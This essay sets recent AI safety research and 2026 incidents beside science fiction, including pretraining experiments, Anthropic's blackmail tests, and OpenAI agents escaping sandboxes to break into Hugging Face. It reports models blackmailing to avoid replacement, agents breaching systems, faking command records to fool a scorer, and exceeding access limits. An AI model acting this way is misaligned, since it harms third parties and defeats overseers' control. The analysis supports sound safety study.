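*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) was the first controlled test of Turner's hypothesis. The researchers trained four models that differed only in the text about AI they learned from. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with nearly all documents about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about one per cent machine-written documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

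The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was bad but would help with many goals, as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources would. In one question, adapted from a passage of *AI 2027*, the model chose whether to make its successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether any effect would spread to topics the documents had not covered.

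| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, covered topics | Bad choices, held-out topics | Covered topics after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The figures in the last column come from tests in which the instructions told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

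The comparison between the first two rows is the most relevant to stories because it concerns text written by people. Removing that text reduced bad choices by 14 percentage points on covered topics and 18 on held-out ones. But the filter removed both fiction, such as passages about HAL, and non-fiction, such as news reports and research papers on how AI might deceive people. The study therefore cannot show how much of the effect, if any, came from fiction.

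The added bad examples had a weaker effect than the phrase "self-fulfilling misalignment" suggests. The researchers presented each question with its two answers in both orders, so a model that chose at random, or always chose the first answer, would score 50 per cent. A rise from 45 to 51 per cent could mean the model had lost a slight preference for good actions without gaining one for bad actions. The bad examples had no effect on held-out topics. After post-training, the model that had seen them made bad choices 21 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training.

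How much the text about bad AI worsened a model depended on when the researchers added it. When they added the bad examples only in the last 9 per cent of training, bad choices rose to 67 per cent, and when they added them at the very end, to 74 per cent. The rates on held-out topics also rose, to 60 and 68 per cent. After post-training, both models still did worse than the baseline, at 42 and 43 per cent. The researchers say they lack a clear explanation for several of these patterns.

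The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to held-out topics. This result calls for caution because the documents described dilemmas much like the test questions and explained why the AI chose well, so they in effect prepared the model for the test. Even the held-out questions had the same format and came from the same field. Choosing between two written answers is also much easier than behaving well over a long task, and models this small cannot carry out long tasks. The good examples also slightly lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

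Tice and colleagues also tried fiction on its own. They trained models on public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than documents that described an AI's choices directly. The researchers suggest that stories are mostly about plot, scenery and other characters, and that their models may have been too small to apply a lesson from a novel to a dilemma about shutdown. If the same is true of bad examples, a novel about a murderous computer may do less harm than an essay explaining why a computer would murder, and academic futurism would influence models more than science fiction does.

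### The blackmail test

The best-known case of a model behaving like a machine in a film comes from a test Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The researchers made the model an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to emails showing that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. It resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs even when it read that the new system shared its values and was more capable. When it had other options, it tended to plead with the people in charge, but the researchers had designed this test to leave it no choice but to blackmail him or accept being replaced.

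The following month, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described similar tests of 16 models from several companies. In the main version, the model had the goal of serving American interests and was due to be replaced by a model with a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. One message from Claude ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

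In May 2026 Anthropic said in a statement on X, quoted by Euronews (2026), that the cause was internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Futurism wrote that Anthropic was blaming the internet at large, while Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), referred only to fiction.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, traces such behaviour to internet text but also finds that the company's own training failed to prevent it. The researchers considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour or bad habits had spread from other parts of training, but settled mainly on a third explanation, a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the test made the model an agent that could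 send emails by itself. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what its pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI.

Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this explanation by changing the AI's name. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude, as if it had stepped out of the character Anthropic had trained. But it still misbehaved often under its own name.

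They also tried several remedies:

- They trained a model on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in staged dilemmas like those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent.
- When the AI in the examples also explained its values and reasons, the rate fell to 3 per cent.
- Conversations in which an AI advised a person with an ethical problem worked as well as a set of staged dilemmas 28 times larger, although in these the AI faced no dilemma of its own.
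- Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants the model to behave, combined with stories about admirable AI characters, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Many showed an AI setting boundaries, taking criticism calmly or getting through an awkward conversation. Anthropic's stories may have worked better than the rewritten novels because they described the AI's reasons for acting, or because Anthropic trained larger models. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind machines would have worked as well.

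According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. A model can pass this test and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations that resembled the test, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found newer models from several companies still secretly changing code or helping with fraud in other staged tests.

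The hopeful stories could have reduced the blackmail even if frightening ones did not cause it. To test the cause, Anthropic would have to pretrain a large model without stories about hostile machines and see whether it still blackmailed people, which none of these experiments did. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

### Other explanations for the blackmail

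The model may simply have followed the plot the researchers gave it. They had repeatedly revised the scenario to make misbehaviour more likely, and they implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody above him could be reached. Anthropic concedes that placing so many important facts close together may have produced a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act must go off later. Having been trained on stories, the model may have treated the executive's affair as a detail the plot would use.

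This explanation does not require any fiction about AI. Blackmail over an affair is a common plot in stories about people, and neither HAL nor Skynet tried it. The researchers supplied the detail of the affair, so it is not evidence of which source the model drew on, whereas the Jones Foods detail was.

One result counts against the idea that the model was knowingly playing a part. In 500 runs, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real situation. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. A model performing for the researchers would be expected to use blackmail more often when it thought it was in a test. The result does not rule out role-play, however, because a character in a thriller would also believe the events were real. What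 a model writes about its situation also may not reveal what determines its behaviour.

Steve Omohundro's argument about shared subgoals offers another explanation, since his chess robot would resist being switched off even if it had never been exposed to fiction. A science fiction writer commenting on the article in Transformer made the same point, saying that machines in fiction and in reality misbehave because it is reasonable from their point of view. In a separate test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals in turn, each conflicting with its company's plans, and an opportunity to leak documents to a rival, without any threat to replace it. It leaked documents with every goal, at rates ranging from 2 per cent when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84 per cent when it was individual autonomy.

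Reasoning from goals explains this leaking better than it explains all of the blackmail. In one version of the blackmail test, the models had no assigned goal, and the emails said that the replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. A model that acted only to get results should have favoured the replacement. GPT-4.1 hardly ever resorted to blackmail in this version but did so in 80 per cent of runs when the goals conflicted, roughly as Omohundro's argument predicts. Claude Opus 4, however, still resorted to blackmail in 86 per cent of runs in the version without a conflict. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, as a computer in a film might. But stories alone cannot explain the difference between the two models either, since both were presumably trained on many of the same ones.

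When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone. This rules out a general tendency to blackmail, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because without a threat or a conflict a model has no reason to resist and no dramatic story to continue. Both explanations may also be partly right. A model could have learned from fiction to expect that an AI wants to survive, and could then have reasoned out a plan to use the opportunity that the researchers' emails gave it.

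Turner told Transformer that much of the misbehaviour researchers find closely matches what people had already described online. Those people may have predicted it correctly, researchers may find only what they look for, or the writing may have helped cause the behaviour. He called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. Tice and colleagues have since found evidence for it in small models answering written questions. Their evidence does not extend to cases such as a large model blackmailing an executive.

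### Filtering, writing or leaving things alone

If stories do make models worse, companies could remove them from the training data. They would probably have to remove research papers and news reports as well, and Transformer notes that this would include its own article. In a forum discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one reader objects that the removed text would contain most of what a model could learn about good and bad behaviour by AI. Without it, a model might be less able to recognise and correct its own misbehaviour.

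The experiment with four models gives companies little reason to filter so broadly. Adding good examples to unfiltered text reduced bad choices to 9 per cent, and also filtering the text reduced them only to 4 per cent.

The case is stronger for removing text that explains how researchers monitor and test AI. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a model without such text would have to work out how to get around security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch. Anthropic now adds machine-readable markers to the research transcripts it publishes so that developers can keep those transcripts out of training data.

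A less drastic proposal is to keep the stories but label them as good or bad during pretraining. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the harmful examples, but that a model trained on labelled stories might learn to recognise bad ones that nobody had labelled.

Other people want to write more hopeful stories. One organisation received a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house", and a group called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of stories for some of Tice and colleagues' experiments. Language models wrote all the good examples in the main experiment, which came to about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), as much text as some 40,000 novels. At that scale, a novelist who made a bleak book cheerful for the sake of future AI would change almost nothing. A very famous story might have more influence, because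 reviews, summaries and jokes repeat it thousands of times.

Some people have told the AI Futures Project to stop publishing scenarios like *AI 2027* in case they cause the misalignment they describe. The project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* rejects this advice. In a passage quoted by Transformer, it argues that if bad stories can make an AI worse, good ones can make it better, so "all you have to do" is supply a million good ones. That is too confident, given how poorly the rewritten novels worked, but the experiments do support the point that companies can correct the balance without asking anyone to stop publishing. Stopping would also deprive the public of warnings that may be right.

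Some commenters on Turner's post worried that critics would use his idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against people who warn about AI, by claiming that the warnings were the real danger. One thought self-censorship would make too little difference to matter among the trillions of tokens in the training data. Another thought that people who write about misaligned AI should at least try to stop companies' programs from collecting their pages, but admitted that no method is foolproof.

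## 2026: real escapes from test environments set beside the stories

Anthropic's blackmail tests used an invented company and executive. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into a real company, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the evaluation organisation METR have published accounts of the escape, so readers can now compare it with the imagined ones.

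### From a missing file to an attack

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to a spreadsheet that an agent in training had to fill in on 8 May. The task required files from the internet, but the sandbox blocked access to them, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent spent a long time trying to reach the files and failed, but it left a stray file on a service that supplied software to many sandboxes. Four days later another agent, which needed a different file, deliberately left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by the end of May they were using the service as a message board.

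After agents overloaded the service, OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and replaced it with a clean copy. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests, including ExploitGym. In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest.

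Within about a day the agents had a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Some agents also found ways onto the internet. On 10 July one of them came across working login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and posted them for the others.

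The attack took over the board on Saturday 11 July, and about 700 agents joined in. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's systems, obtained more passwords and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face locked them out on Monday. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test.

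### Why the agents did it

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks, 22 per cent of the test, made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR thinks most of them hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected such a scorer to check how they had obtained the flag.

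METR's explanation fits the facts better, because an agent convinced that its task is impossible would not expect to find a solution to steal. METR had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classed information about the scorer as a reason for 97 of them and the main reason for about 60. These figures are rough, because METR's staff did not have time to check the sorting carefully.

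The agents broke into a company to fool a scorer that they thought was enforcing a rule about how they obtained their flags. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

They also knew that the attack was out of bounds. One agent noted this in its reasoning and then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the attack was malicious and did not take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to a dataset because it would be manipulative, although METR thinks that agent probably took part in the break-in. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

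### What people noticed

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack. In late May a team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing notes, and the staff on call advised that it need not be stopped. On 5 July staff investigating the overloaded service found that agents had taken control of it. They repaired the damage, but the leaders responsible for such incidents did not realise that the agents were communicating or why that mattered.

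Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe. On 20 July, while investigating an alarm about an intrusion into its research computers, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. It told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI then quickly stopped the ExploitGym tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and reported all work with that family of models shut down by 23 July. However, it found one more copy running on 29 July.

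This was loss of control under the European Union's definition, because OpenAI could not direct agents whose activity it had not understood. The International AI Safety Report's definition excludes it, because OpenAI could regain control as soon as it looked at what the agents were doing.

METR's account also has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from their report, and the later intrusion into OpenAI's computers was outside the scope of their investigation. They also could not read most of the evidence. Reading the messages and files alone, at ten seconds each, would take one person nearly five working weeks, and the agents had produced them in about five days. METR therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was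 reading, and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

### Claude on real websites

After the attack, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from its own records and confirmed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection live.

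The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that none of the models had decided to break out. They reached networks that the sandbox should have blocked, so these incidents are technically escapes, but the models had no barrier to get past. The closest fictional parallel is *WarGames*, whose computer can't tell a simulated war from a real one.

In a British government test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. The internet connection was deliberate, so going online was not an escape. In nine of 43 runs, however, the model went beyond the intended limits and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

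Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers milder cases. Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, got around limits on its own browsing tool, reached data that required a fee or a pass, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

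In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given. OpenAI uses the same word to explain why its agents kept going.

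### The four questions

The table puts the four questions asked earlier of *Frankenstein* to six other works and to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Work or event | Why it acts against people | What contains it | How it gets out | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 and 1872 | It has no need to, since people come to depend on it | Nothing | No escape | A professor, who persuades his country |
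| *Colossus*, 1966 | Ruling people is the surest way to prevent war | Nothing; its walls keep people out | No escape; it demands a line to its Soviet counterpart | Its designer, who cannot stop it |
| Wiener, 1960 | Its owner asked for the wrong thing | The owner's power to step in | It acts before he does | The owner, too late |
| *The Terminator*, 1984 | It decides that all people are a threat | Nothing | No escape; it already controls the weapons | Nobody in time |
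| Vinge, 1993 | It wants to be free | A locked house with a narrow data link | Its advice leads its keepers to free it | Its keepers, too late |
| Bostrom, 2003 and 2014 | People are in the way of its goal | A box, and the people who read its messages | It behaves well until they let it out | Nobody until its behaviour changes |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | They are trying to pass a test | Sandboxes without direct internet access | Through flaws in a shared service | Hugging Face within days; OpenAI only after several warnings |

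### What the forecasters got right

Of the stories, Norbert Wiener's bottle factory most closely matches the models' motive. OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at exploiting software, but they passed by obtaining a flag, much as the factory's machinery made bottles when its owner wanted profit. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that such cheating became more common as training went on.

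Unlike the factory's owner, OpenAI had also stated what it really wanted. Its instructions made clear that only the intended flaw counted, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. Their behavior is closer to that of Nick Bostrom's paperclip machine, which understands what people want and treats it as an obstacle. The resemblance is only partial, because the paperclip machine would not have shared the agents' scruples about emailing a stranger.

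Steve Omohundro's prediction that machines with quite different goals would gather resources also holds up well. Two-thirds of the 100 agents in METR's sample said they joined the attack partly out of interest in shared equipment or passwords, although their tasks required neither. But these agents were being tested on breaking into software, so it was an obvious thing for them to try. An agent that hoarded computing power during an unrelated task, such as planning a holiday, would be better evidence for Omohundro's prediction.

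Vernor Vinge correctly predicted that confinement would leak, but he was wrong about how. In his locked house, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's role-plays and in *Ex Machina*, the weak point is a person the prisoner can persuade. OpenAI's agents got out through a service, without persuading anyone. The service existed because sandboxed agents need software to do their work, so the weakness came from making the confined machine useful. OpenAI has concluded that barriers must be independent of one another, so that one failure does not open them all. Eric Drexler set the same condition for the spare cables in his bridge analogy in 1986.

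Wiener's warning that people may not know when to use the off switch also applies, though speed was only part of the problem. The alarms worked and OpenAI had weeks to act on them, but its staff treated each one as a separate fault. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" describes this better than any of the forecasts, because its citizens complain about each breakdown and then get used to it.

### What they missed

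Machines join forces in *R.U.R.*, in *Colossus*, and in I. J. Good's joke about oracles uniting, but none of the six works in the table has anything like 1,200 agents organising themselves. The agents divided up the work, invented mailboxes and signatures, and handed over their notes when their time was running out. One took over another's research and was soon giving out about a tenth of the assignments on the board. They also made mistakes. One agent accidentally impersonated another, and one asked for objections to a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead.

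The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves is even further from the stories. HAL kills to avoid disconnection, and Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it could then play no more games. Several of OpenAI's agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs. One reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Omohundro's argument can explain why an agent with no prospects would not resist being shut down, but not why it would help other agents. OpenAI's explanation for the help is that it had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and they began to collaborate in places where nobody had asked them to.

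None of the agents awakened the way Skynet or Arthur C. Clarke's telephone network does. The most cinematic line METR quotes, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", came from an agent excited about getting help with a test. METR does not list hostility to people among the motives.

The stories also contain little about cleaning up after an escape. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists replaced passwords, stricter controls, a report to the police and a better alarm that reaches somebody within minutes on "any day of the week". Novelists have little reason to write about such measures. The best precedent for this kind of response is the runaway worm at Xerox, whose makers later built a program to monitor its successors.

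### A bull in the next field

Much of the resemblance between the forecasts and the attack would fit almost any accident. OpenAI's agents had an unwanted aim, the barrier had a gap, and the overseers noticed late. All three are also true when a bull pushes through a hedge to reach better grass and the farmer finds out later, yet nobody would credit Wiener with predicting that. These similarities are therefore weak evidence of anyone's foresight.

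Better evidence comes from behaviour that an escaped bull would not show, such as knowing that it is breaking a rule or forging a record of having stayed in its field. Some of OpenAI's agents did roughly that. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had faked the record of a command they ran, in small trials of a method for fooling the scorer. Bostrom expected machines to deceive whoever was testing them, and the lost robot in Isaac Asimov's 1947 story did so.

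Even here the match is imperfect, because Bostrom's machine hides its intentions from people, whereas these agents were deceiving a program and wrote out their plans in reasoning that OpenAI kept. METR found very little sign of agents trying to avoid detection by people. That is reassuring about these models, but it is partly because the agents wanted a pass, which a human reader could not have given them.

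Of the six stories, *The Terminator* resembles the 2026 escapes least. Its networked defence computer turns on everyone in an instant, which has almost nothing in common with a large group of agents trying to get good scores.

### How fiction framed the news

Reporters still made comparisons to fiction. A writer for Fortune (2026) printed out Hugging Face's 23-page account to read on the underground and called it "my strange, stapled sci-fi novel". The writer was describing how the account felt to read and did not claim that a novel had predicted the events.

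Hugging Face instead compared the attack with a forecast, writing in a passage quoted by Cyber Daily that it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario "the industry has been forecasting". At the time, it did not yet know whose agents they were. The scenario accurately described what Hugging Face saw, but not the cause. An attacker normally has a person behind it who wants something from the victim, and here there was no such person.

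Some commentators objected to calling the models rogue. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that about 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI". He wants to distinguish between what the models did, what the surrounding system allowed, and what Hugging Face confirmed. This distinction is sensible, and it suits Anthropic's four incidents particularly well because the fault lay mainly in the set-up.

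It doesn't excuse everything OpenAI's agents did. Eoin Higgins denied that the agents were cheating or hacking, but many of them acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. "Rogue" is a fair description if it means only that a system knowingly exceeded its instructions, but it is misleading if it suggests malice.

### What changed afterwards

The companies changed their practice first. OpenAI stopped all training of the research model on 25 July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also suspended some training and cybersecurity tests, and that both companies repeated calls to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that watches for attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person. Southern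 (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that by October Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These restrictions suggest that the companies considered the danger real.

The research group METR called for outsiders to investigate such incidents routinely. According to The Decoder, it wanted them to ask whether the agents had tried to deceive people, whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether training had caused the behaviour. These are questions about motive, which a report on an ordinary computer break-in would hardly need to ask about the software. METR's own investigation covered only the question of deception.

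There is less evidence that the attack changed anyone's forecast dates. When *AI 2027* brought its forecasts forward in November, it relied mainly on evidence that AI was speeding up research. An escape shows that people can fail to contain the systems they already have, but not how soon they will build better ones. The public's current expectations are harder to establish, since headlines can't substitute for a survey.

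In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked how an Anthropic model had tried to obtain money, how close it came, and when the company's staff must report incidents to their leaders and the government. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the October disclosures prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

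California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Novelists and philosophers had been describing machines that escape human control for more than a century and a half, but OpenAI could not have learned from such general warnings which service to watch in July. The alarms that the company's own systems raised on 27 June and 5 July are much stronger evidence that it could have foreseen the attack.
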